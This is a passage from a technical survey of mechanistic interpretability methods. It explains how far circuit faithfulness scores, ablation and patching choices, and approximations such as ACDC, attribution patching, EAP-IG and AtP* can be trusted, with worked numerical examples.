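If activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, independent direction, a move of 5 from the mean is 0.5 standard deviations along the first and 5 along the second. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) measures distance this way after reducing the number of dimensions, and treats an activation as off-distribution if it is farther from the mean than 95% of natural ones.

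*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a library for studying the reward models that score a language model's answers during training, includes a similar check. It flags distant patches and labels them harmless if their effect is small and pernicious if it is large. The harmless label is reasonable, although a small effect in one context doesn't rule out a large one in another. Calling a patch pernicious because its effect is large is doubtful, since a genuine mechanism also produces a large effect. The flags also don't reliably show which successes to trust. In Liu and Chen's benchmark, the Mahalanobis distance scored anywhere from 0.28 to 0.82 at picking out wrong-mechanism successes.

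Intervening at a control position helps test whether an effect comes from general disruption. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) intervened on Gemma 3 at two adjacent token positions. The activations changed by a similar amount at both, but only the intervention at the first position strongly affected the confidence that the model expressed. This is good evidence against general disruption, but it doesn't rule out a hidden pathway that is accessible only from the first position. The paper also reports that altered and clean activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99, which it describes as well within the natural range. That range is 0.997 to 1.000, so a value just above 0.99 would fall outside it.

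| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural activations | Large departures where the researcher intervenes | Small changes that switch on a hidden pathway |
| Same-sized change at a control position | General disruption | A pathway specific to the target position |
| Removing the part of a direction that later weights ignore | Dormant directions of the kind Makelov and colleagues describe | Pathways that don't rely on an ignored part |
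| Clamping later neurons to their natural ranges | Dependence on neurons outside those ranges | In-range combinations and pathways through attention |
| Repeating the intervention in new contexts | Changes in behaviour that the first prompts hid | Changes in contexts that nobody tried |

Distances are still worth reporting because they show how unusual an intervention was, but a small distance shouldn't count as evidence that the model used its normal mechanism. For a trained direction in an MLP layer, removing the ignored part is the most informative first test. Searching for a direction in the residual stream instead avoids the specific problem that Makelov and colleagues found, because everything that earlier components pass to later layers at that position goes through the residual stream. For important claims, clamping is a useful second test.

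### Which methods are most exposed

No experiment has compared all the methods in this respect, so the order below rests partly on how each one chooses its values.

| Exposure | Method | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| None from the method itself | Probing, attention inspection | They leave every activation unchanged |
| Lower | Resampling or interchange of a whole activation between closely matched prompts | The activation is natural and most of its context agrees with it |
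| Medium | Resampling from random inputs, path patching | Natural values meet in combinations that may never occur |
| Medium to high | Mean ablation, zero ablation | The value itself may never occur |
| Highest | Optimised constants, trained subspace swaps | Training selects whatever value or direction gives the desired output |

In models whose activations centre on zero, mean and zero ablation may disturb the network less than resampling an activation that contradicts the rest of the prompt. Adding Gaussian noise to the token vectors belongs near the bottom of the table, because every layer then processes an input unlike anything in training.

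Probing and attention inspection don't alter activations, so they can't switch on a hidden pathway, but they can still mislead when the inputs change. A probe trained on one kind of prompt, like the truth probe fitted only on ally contexts, may fail on another. Measuring the distance between altered and natural activations can't detect this problem, so the researcher has to test the probe, or inspect the attention maps again, on the kinds of prompt the claim is meant to cover.

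## Faithfulness and uniqueness: what a circuit's score supports

Ablating a single head puts one unusual value into the network. To score a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it at once, so the remaining components run in a context that the model may never produce by itself. A high score, such as the 87% for the IOI circuit, does not by itself show that the model uses that circuit to perform the task.

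### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when the model runs with every head outside the circuit C ablated, and let M be the full model. C∖K is the circuit with a set of its components, K, also ablated.

| Criterion | Question | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the circuit perform like the full model? | F(C) is close to F(M) |
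| Completeness | Does the circuit include everything the model uses? | F(C∖K) is close to F(M∖K) for every subset K of C |
| Minimality | Does every component contribute? | For each component v in C, there is some K for which ablating v as well changes F(C∖K) a lot |

Suppose a model contains two separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, and either one is enough to get a score of 1. A researcher who finds only C₁ has a perfectly faithful circuit, because F(C₁) = F(M) = 1. The completeness test, with K set to all of C₁, ablates K from both the proposed circuit and the full model. The proposed circuit then scores 0, but the full model still has C₂ and scores 1. This difference of 1 shows that C₁ is incomplete. The two circuits together pass the minimality test, because once C₂ is ablated, ablating any necessary part of C₁ lowers the score from 1 to 0.

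For the IOI circuit, F(M) is 3.56 and F(C) is 0.46 (13%) lower. Every component passed the minimality test, though some contributed as little as 1% of the original logit difference. Completeness was harder to establish because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The discrepancy was small when K was a random subset or a whole class of heads. But when Wang and colleagues built up K one component at a time to make the discrepancy as large as possible, they found sets where it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. They could not interpret most of these sets, which mixed heads from several classes.

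They also scored a smaller circuit that left out the backup and negative heads. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, but it was easier to prove incomplete. Judging by faithfulness alone would therefore have meant choosing the circuit that left out more of the mechanism.

All of these tests left the MLP layers intact. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the MLP layers after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The 87% score therefore depends on the model's MLP layers as well as the 26 heads.

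Many later papers also subtract a baseline. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. If the full model scores 3.5, the circuit 3.0 and the fully ablated model 0.5, this gives 2.5 / 3.0, or 83%, while dividing 3.0 by 3.5 gives 86%. Either version can exceed 100% if the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does.

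### The inference from score to mechanism

"This circuit scores well" supports "this is how the model does the task" only with four further premises:

1. The score measures the circuit, and not mainly the way the researcher tested it.
2. A circuit with a higher score is a better account of the model's behaviour.
3. No substantially different circuit, and no different reading of the same circuit, fits equally well.
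4. The circuit describes one mechanism that the model uses across the task's inputs, and that is specific to this task.

Researchers have tested all four, and each fails in at least some cases.

### How much the score depends on the test

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven circuit studies and found that no two were the same. They then rescored the IOI circuit, varying one choice at a time. One choice was whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node replaces a component's entire output, whereas ablating an edge replaces only what the component sends to one later component.

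| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Higher |
| Replace with resampled activations instead of means | Lower (significant for nodes but not for edges) |
| Ablate at every token position, not only outside the positions the circuit names | Lower |
| Average over more prompts to compute the mean | Higher |
| Use prompts where the recipient's name comes second instead of first | Higher |
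| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

Depending on the combination, the published 87% could rise above 100% or fall below 0%. A score below 0% means that the circuit scored the wrong name above the right one. Wang and colleagues had proposed specific connections at specific token positions, so the most direct test ablates edges and distinguishes between positions. The median score in that test was well over 100%, which means that the circuit matched the full model poorly, even though such a high score looks like success.

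The last row of the table is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose there are two prompts:

| | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.0 | 137.5% |

Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average logit difference by the model's, which here gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two percentages instead gives 137.5%. The second method gives a lot of weight to prompts where the model's logit difference is close to zero, because that difference is the denominator. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the score for that prompt is 10,000%. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

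Dividing the averages is the better default for this reason, but it hides how much the score varies between prompts. A circuit that recovers 50% of the logit difference on half the prompts and 150% on the rest can score 100% overall without matching the model on any prompt. For the IOI circuit, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and recommend reporting the worst cases too.

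An evaluation may also test a larger circuit than the one a paper presents, because it includes connections that the circuit leaves out. For example, when an algorithm selects a single connection from a head to a later MLP layer, many evaluations keep all of that head's outgoing connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* calls this source-level evaluation and reports that, on a copying task, it raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

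Some of these choices have a right answer. If a researcher describes a circuit as a set of connections, the test should ablate connections, and if the description names token positions, the test should ablate at specific positions. Other choices, such as the replacement value, change what counts as part of the task, as they did in the compiled X-Proportion model. Faithfulness is therefore still meaningful, but a percentage is hard to interpret without its method, and researchers can't compare percentages from different methods.

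### When a higher score picks the worse circuit

Even with a fixed method, the score has to rank circuits correctly, because search algorithms use it to decide what to keep. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this on pairs of circuits of equal size. For each circuit they measured two things:

- F, the faithfulness score, is the negative of the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's, so higher is better.
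- Q is the share of new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, with resampled activations outside the circuit. On one task, Greater-Than, Q instead counts valid answers.

A pair is misranked if F prefers the circuit with the lower Q. The evaluation used ten small models whose mechanisms are known by construction and four tasks with published circuits: indirect object identification (IOI), completing a year range with a later year (Greater-Than), completing Python documentation (Docstring), and predicting acronyms.

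The first experiment used no search algorithm and instead swapped some of a published circuit's components for components from outside it, keeping the size the same, then compared the resulting circuits with one another. Each entry is the share of pairs misranked, with the average loss in Q for those pairs in parentheses.

| Task | Resampled | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8 points) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
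| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronym | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

On Greater-Than with zero replacement, the score ranked the pairs about as well as chance would. On IOI, though, mean replacement misranked more pairs than zero replacement did.

Geng and colleagues then compared circuits found by four automatic search algorithms. On the tasks with published circuits, F misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs under resampling, depending on the algorithm. Overall rates were similar when they used logit difference or a difference in probabilities instead. Counting each replacement method separately, all three metrics ranked the worse circuit above the better one in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons.

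These rates make misranking sound more serious than it typically is. With resampling, choosing the better-scoring circuit from a misranked pair of discovered circuits lowered Q by only 0.9 to 2.0 points on average. On IOI, Q comes from 100 prompts with three replacements each, so one point is three answers out of 300. Some reversals are also unsurprising because F and Q measure different things. If the full model gives "Mary" 51% and "John" 49%, a circuit that gives them 49% and 51% has a KL divergence of only 0.0008 but changes the answer. A circuit that gives them 80% and 20% keeps the answer, although its divergence is 0.21. Near ties are a less plausible explanation for the large losses under zero replacement.

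### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking partly to context distortion. The components inside a circuit still read from the residual stream, which now contains replacement values from everything outside it. One circuit may perform better with those values than another for reasons unrelated to how the model normally works. Resampled activations can cause this too.

To test the explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs with a loss of at least 0.5 points that were also misranked on new prompts. They left both circuits unchanged but restored some of the connections outside them to their original values for the current prompt. They tried up to 50 sets of connections for each pair, and counted a success only if the same set also corrected the ranking on new prompts. This corrected 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 originally tested with resampling. In 60 cases,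 restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

This is good evidence that the surrounding context can determine which circuit looks better, but weaker evidence that context distortion is the main cause of misranking in general. The pairs were not a random sample, and a search with up to 50 attempts might also reverse many correct rankings. The restored values may supply information the circuit can't compute by itself. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this and present restoration as a diagnostic, not as a better score.

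A more basic objection to using Q as the standard is that Q is itself a resampling score. It doesn't measure the model's mechanism directly, and resampling may distort that mechanism too. The 53.4% on Greater-Than therefore shows that zero replacement and resampling rank circuits very differently, but concluding that resampling is right requires a further argument.

Geng and colleagues give two reasons to trust Q. The known mechanisms of the ten small models score between 97% and 100%, and damaging a published circuit usually lowers its Q. For IOI, replacing three quarters of the circuit lowered Q from 99% to 48%. But the published Docstring circuit has a Q of only 34%, and three of the four algorithms found circuits that scored higher on average. Q is a reasonable test of whether a circuit preserves behaviour under resampling, but as Geng and colleagues say, a circuit can match the model's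 outputs without using the same mechanism.

A large difference in faithfulness between circuits can be informative if it persists under more than one replacement value and on new prompts, but a small difference is a poor reason to discard a circuit.

### Several explanations can fit one network

Suppose a network computes whether exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is on (the XOR function). It has two hidden neurons, h₁ = a + b and h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1), and outputs h₁ − 2h₂.

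| Inputs on | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two accounts fit every row. In one, h₁ detects "at least one is on", h₂ detects "both are on", and the output combines them. In the other, h₁ already holds the answer, with 1 meaning yes and 0 or 2 meaning no, and the output copies it.

An intervention can separate these two claims. If we set h₂ to 0 when both inputs are on, the output changes from 0 to 2. That fits the claim that the output combines the two neurons and contradicts the claim that it copies an answer from h₁.

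Interventions don't always settle the matter, however. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions that were small enough for them to enumerate the candidate explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed XOR. They found uniqueness failing in four ways:

- Several circuits reproduced the network's answers without error.
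- A single circuit allowed several consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates.
- Several algorithms had an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.
- A single algorithm fitted several different groups of neurons perfectly.

These explanations are strictly incompatible because they address the same behaviour at the same level of detail but disagree about which algorithm the network runs or where in the network that algorithm runs. The standard criteria gave no reason to prefer one over another.

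A network with six hidden neurons may not be representative of a language model. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines non-uniqueness in a way that applies to larger models. It calls a circuit ε-faithful if its accuracy is no more than ε below the full model's, and non-uniqueness is strong if two ε-faithful circuits share few connections. For example, two circuits of 100 connections each that share 10 have 190 distinct connections in total, so their overlap is 10/190, or about 5%. This definition of faithfulness is lenient in that it includes circuits that correct the model's mistakes.

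*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested pretrained models from three families on natural-language questions. It tested every subset of the group of neurons that a typical demonstration would report, rather than searching the whole model. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This suggests that researchers could reduce non-uniqueness by choosing prompts that the model answers confidently.

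### Different circuits, same computation

Two different circuits can also reflect the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". For each model, the researchers ran the search three times on tokens from each of four frequency bands, from rare to common, and three times on a mixed control.

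The circuits had different connections in each band, but this may not mean that the models copy rare and common tokens in different ways. Connections found in only one band also improved performance on the others. In the four larger models, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Repeating the search within one band also produced different circuits. The paper concludes that the search algorithm samples from a set of interchangeable circuits.

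A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests can detect a real difference. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the original tests then found differences in both structure and function in those six. The tests didn't examine token positions or features inside a component, so the Pythia models could still specialise at those levels.

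This kind of non-uniqueness is fairly harmless. If redundant connections carry the same information, it matters little which one a search algorithm keeps, and the researcher can repeat the search and report the connections that recur. The XOR results are more serious because the competing explanations describe different algorithms.

### One circuit, several mechanisms

A single faithful circuit can also combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B on an equal mix of two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model receives "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and outputs what box D contains.

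| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, but the mixed circuit scores at least as well as both of them. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A researcher who mistook the mixed prompts for a single task would see high faithfulness and no sign of two mechanisms.

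The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks by changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter, then tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs, both circuits transferred in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit found on questions about the first entity in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

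The 86 one-way cases are ambiguous because one variant's mechanism may include the other's. The 7 pairs that failed in both directions are stronger evidence of separate mechanisms, and they occurred only on IOI and entity binding. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which connections seem to matter for each, then searching for a circuit in each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, not as confirmed mechanisms.

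### Consistent across inputs, specific to the task

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures both halves of the fourth premise, on six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. A circuit is consistent if most of the same parts recur across examples of the task. It is specific if ablating it damages its own task more than ablating the circuits of other tasks does:

specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating the other tasks' circuits

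The study extracted a circuit for each example, then formed a task circuit from the parts that appeared in at least half of the examples. It did this for whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and for individual MLP neurons. These results come from one of its two search methods, EAP-IG:

| | Whole components | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that is in the task circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
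| Average specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of whole components are consistent but hardly specific. Ablating another task's circuit hurts performance on a task nearly as much as ablating its own circuit. Circuits of neurons are specific but inconsistent, and in Gemma 2 2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features behaved much like them. For most tasks, ablating component or neuron circuits did more damage than ablating random sets of the same size and type. This comparison is the usual evidence that a circuit matters, but it didn't reveal the low specificity of component circuits or the inconsistency of neuron circuits.

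The lack of specificity may be partly real. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. These blocks may do general work that every task needs. If so, including them in a circuit for addition is correct but doesn't explain how the model adds. Addition was the only task with clear evidence of specialised components. In comparisons between pairs of tasks, ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

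The search method affected the circuits more than the task did. The study's two methods produced circuits for the same task that overlapped by 0.23 on average at the level of components, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Similarity between two circuits is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism unless the researcher also compares circuits for unrelated tasks.

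### Stating assumptions and alternatives

Papers can respond to these problems by making narrower claims. Joshi and colleagues recommend that a paper name its estimand, the interventions it relies on, and the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that the available evidence cannot tell apart. For the IOI circuit, the estimand could be the average logit difference on the 15 templates after replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with its mean over three-name prompts. The equivalence class would contain every circuit with about the same score, including circuits that no one has looked for.

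Researchers can't list every faithful circuit in a large model, but they can find some of them. Repeating the search with different prompts and random seeds shows which connections are stable, and searching for a faithful circuit that has little overlap with those already found shows how different an alternative can be. "The circuit for IOI" would then become a claim about what all the faithful circuits found so far have in common.

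Lin and Liu make a similar proposal, based on econometrics, where authors routinely state the assumptions that a causal claim needs. A paper should say whether its claim is causal, name the strategy behind it, number its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. For activation patching, they list three:

- The circuit includes every causal pathway for the behaviour.
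- Patching doesn't switch on a dormant parallel pathway.
- The metric captures the behaviour in question.

They argue that a good faithfulness score doesn't establish these assumptions, because a circuit can score well when they are false.

To show that papers rarely state such assumptions, two people coded 30 interpretability papers and found none with a dedicated section for them. But they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would not appear. A smaller audit, with only one coder, searched the main texts of ten papers. It also found no dedicated section, but six papers discussed assumptions in part. Counting sections also misses some good practice. Wang and colleagues had no section on assumptions, but they defined completeness, searched for violations and reported finding some.

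The two coders also judged whether each paper used a metric such as faithfulness as causal support without separately stating assumptions. Of the 30 papers, 19 to 26 did, depending on how the coders resolved disagreements. The audit illustrates this practice better than it measures how common it is, and Lin and Liu describe it similarly.

Some papers already limit their claims in this way. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) look for heads in Pythia 410M that respond to how often a symbol appears in the prompt. They number the assumptions behind their mathematical results and use "necessity" and "sufficiency" only for the results of two specific tests. They also note that patching their chosen heads doesn't show that those heads would be enough on their own, because the rest of the model is still running.

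### Whether usefulness is test enough

Another response is that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation is useful. Joshi and colleagues attribute this kind of position to Neel Nanda and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that interpretability researchers should choose measurable tasks where success would bring them closer to their real goal, and judge methods by how well they do on those tasks. Méloux and colleagues also consider accepting any explanation that lets people predict or control the network, even if others would work equally well.

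Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail in the real application. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which failed when the inputs changed. The pragmatist can answer that the solution is a better test task, which is right for many purposes. If someone wants to remove an unwanted behaviour and can check the result on realistic inputs, it makes little difference which of several equivalent circuits they edit. But nobody can test a model in every situation it will meet, and competing explanations may predict different behaviour in the untested ones, so it matters which explanation is true.

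Wang and colleagues made a useful prediction that can be tested without ablation. According to their explanation, GPT-2 small finds the recipient by detecting which name repeats, so repeating both names should confuse it. They tried prompts in which John and Mary go to the store, the next sentence is "Mary had a good day", and John then gives someone a bottle of milk. The model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors.

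Because the model runs normally in this test, context distortion and hidden pathways can't affect the result. The test supports the proposed algorithm but not the list of 26 heads, since any circuit that detects repeated names would lead to the same prediction. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

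## The cost of automation

Repeating a circuit search on new prompts, trying a second replacement value and ablating components in groups all make a result more trustworthy, but they multiply the number of runs. Software can do much of this work, either by running every experiment exactly, which takes a lot of computation, or by using a faster approximation, which introduces errors. Either way, someone still has to write the prompts and decide what to test.

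| Method | Computation | Human work | Errors from approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | One run per input, then a small training job | Labels for the property and controls for confounds | None in the activations, which the researcher reads exactly |
| Attention inspection | One run per prompt, with storage that grows with the square of its length | Interpreting the maps | None, unless the researcher averages over heads or prompts |
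| Zero ablation | One run per component and prompt | Prompts and a metric | None if exact; a gradient estimate is risky when activations lie far from zero |
| Mean ablation | As for zero ablation, plus one pass over the reference set | Prompts, a metric and a reference set | None if exact; a gradient estimate can miss large effects |
| Resampling ablation | As for zero ablation, plus the runs that supply replacements | Usually prompt pairs that line up token by token | As for mean ablation |
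| Path patching | At least one run per connection and prompt pair | Aligned pairs and a choice of graph | None if exact; gradient estimates can misrank connections |
| Interchange intervention | Two runs per test, plus training if the researcher uses DAS | An algorithm, its variables and pairs with predicted outputs | None for a direct swap; a trained direction may fit only its training pairs |

### Counting the runs for GPT-2 small

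Patching each of GPT-2 small's 156 components (144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers) separately on 500 prompt pairs takes 156 × 500 = 78,000 patched runs, plus 1,000 runs to record the activations. This is manageable for such a small model.

Connections, or edges, are far more numerous. Each head has three inputs (query, key and value), and each input reads from the token vectors and from every component in earlier layers. Each MLP layer reads from the same sources and from the heads in its own layer, and the final logits read from everything. That makes 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the logits, or 32,491 in total. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) gives the figure as 32,000. Patching every edge on 500 pairs takes about 16.2 million runs, or twice that if the implementation needs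 two runs per edge.

A gradient approximation takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, however many components or edges the researcher wants to score.

| What the researcher scores on 500 pairs | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| 156 components, exactly | 78,000 | 0 |
| 32,491 edges, exactly | 16.2 million | 0 |
| All components or all edges, by gradient | 1,000 | 500 |

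A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the computation in the last row is equivalent to about 2,000 forward passes. Patching the components takes 39 times as much, and patching the edges takes about 8,000 times as much.

The gap widens as the parts get smaller and the models get larger. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count each neuron separately at each position and find 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on a 1,024-token prompt, too many to patch one by one.

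### ACDC: a backward sweep with a threshold

Conmy and colleagues automated the search that Wang and colleagues had done by hand for the IOI circuit. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), patches edges exactly and works backwards from the output:

1. Start with the full graph, and choose a threshold τ.
2. Take the components in order from the output to the input.
3. For each edge into the current component, overwrite it with its value from the counterfactual prompt. Keep all previously removed edges overwritten too.
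4. Measure how much the KL divergence from the full model's output rises.
5. If it rises by less than τ, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise restore it.

For example, let τ be 0.01 and suppose that removing an edge raises the divergence from 0.020 to 0.027. The rise of 0.007 is below τ, so the edge is removed. The threshold limits the rise from each removal but not the total rise. A hundred removals that each add 0.007 would raise the divergence by 0.7, so the researcher has to check the finished circuit as a whole. The result can also depend on the order of the sweep, as it did in one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments.

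On the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 edges. All of them were in the circuit researchers had found manually, and they covered all five of its component types. ACDC did worse on heads that lower the correct answer's logit. With logit difference as the metric, it didn't recover the Negative Name Mover Heads of the IOI circuit, and with KL divergence it recovered them only at very small thresholds. Conmy and colleagues caution that the manual circuits probably contain extra edges and miss important ones, so agreement with them is an imperfect standard.

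ACDC is slow because it needs new runs for every edge it considers. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that ACDC took about five hours on an A100 GPU to find a circuit for a single IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large, while gradient methods took less than ten seconds.

### Attribution patching

The gradient method is called attribution patching. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes it as treating the model as a linear function near one of the two prompts. Let a be a component's activation on the clean prompt, a′ its activation on the counterfactual prompt, and m the metric. Then

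estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∇m(a)

The gradient ∇m(a) gives the rate at which the metric changes with each number in a. If a = (1, 2), a′ = (3, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2), the estimate is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 1.2. The two forward passes give a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient. This version estimates the effect of noising. To estimate the effect of denoising, the researcher takes the gradient on the counterfactual prompt and uses a − a′ instead of a′ − a.

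Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to a connection from a sender u to a receiver v:

score(u → v) = (u′ − u) · ∇m(input of v)

It multiplies the change in what u sends by the metric's sensitivity to what v receives.

Nanda found the approximation decent for small pieces, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the residual stream. Overwriting the whole stream at a position changes far more of the model's state, so a linear approximation is less accurate. Nanda recommends using the method to generate hypotheses and testing them with other experiments.

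### How a saturated softmax hides an effect

A gradient describes only what happens after a very small change. Attention weights show why this matters. If only one token's attention score s varies, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, and the weight on that token is

w = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose a head's score for "Mary" is 8 on the clean prompt and −2 on the counterfactual prompt. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.119, a change of −0.880. But at s = 8 the curve's slope is only w(1 − w) = 0.000335. Attribution patching multiplies this slope by the change in score, −10, and estimates a change of −0.003, so a head that almost stops attending to "Mary" appears to have almost no effect.

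Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two states. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) uses

score(u → v) = (u′ − u) · (1/Z) Σₖ ∇m(input of v at step k)

where Z is the number of steps. If the score for "Mary" moves through 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, the average slope is 0.0751 and the estimate is −0.751, about 85% of the true change.

One version of EAP-IG interpolates between the two prompts' token vectors and takes one forward and one backward pass per step. With five steps and 500 prompt pairs, that is about 3,500 forward passes, including those that record the activations, and 2,500 backward passes. Another version interpolates the activations layer by layer, so the number of passes also grows with the number of layers.

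Kramár and colleagues address saturation more directly with AtP\*, which recomputes the attention weights exactly with the counterfactual query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the example, this gives the true change of −0.880. For all queries and keys together, the correction takes less computation than two forward passes.

AtP\* also reduces the errors that arise when effects cancel. Suppose a component's direct effect is 2.0 and its effect through later layers is −1.8, for a true total of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 10%, the estimated total is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true value. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates, so the two effects no longer cancel in every pass. This adds 12 backward passes per pair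 for GPT-2 small. The correction helps less when the researcher averages over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead estimate the error from the curvature of the metric. Let δ = a′ − a, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of m. Then

true effect = ∇m(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as the size of the second term divided by the size of the first. A score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. In the "Mary" example the score is about 5, a clear sign that the estimate is unreliable, but adding the second term only changes the estimate to −0.020. For large changes like this one, they split the change into smaller steps and correct each one.

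| Estimate of the change in attention weight | Value |
|---|---|
| True change | −0.880 |
| Attribution patching | −0.003 |
| With one curvature correction | −0.020 |
| Integrated gradients, five steps | −0.751 |
| Curvature correction, five steps | −0.950 |
| AtP\*, recomputing the softmax | −0.880 |

The softmax is the only nonlinear step in this example, which favours AtP\*. Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error in real models comes from the rest of the network. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the whole later computation was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). This is a good reason not to rely on corrections based on one neuron's curvature. It is a weaker criticism of AtP\* on queries and keys, because AtP\* recomputes the softmax instead of estimating its curvature.

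### Learned masks

All of these methods score one component or edge at a time. A learned mask considers them together. Each edge e gets a number zₑ between 0 and 1 that mixes its two values:

value sent = zₑ × clean value + (1 − zₑ) × counterfactual value

Gradient descent then adjusts all the masks to minimise

KL divergence from the full model + λ Σₑ zₑ

The first term keeps the model's behaviour intact, and the second removes edges. A larger λ gives a smaller circuit. After training, the researcher rounds each mask to 0 or 1 and leaves the model's own weights unchanged.

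Because the masks train jointly, this method can find pairs of edges that matter only in combination. But like other trained searches, it can also find a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Conmy and colleagues tested for this risk on networks with reset weights, which cannot do the task. Masks that replaced activations with zeros still improved these networks' output, and masks that used counterfactual activations did so to some extent. Conmy and colleagues take this as a sign that mask training is more likely than ACDC to find circuits that don't exist.

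### How close the approximations come

Kramár and colleagues compared approximate and exact rankings in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than any of the other fast methods they tried, and AtP\* missed fewer of them. Many of attribution patching's worst misses were queries and keys whose attention weights changed greatly, as saturation would predict. The study compared ranks, so it doesn't establish whether the estimated effect sizes were accurate.

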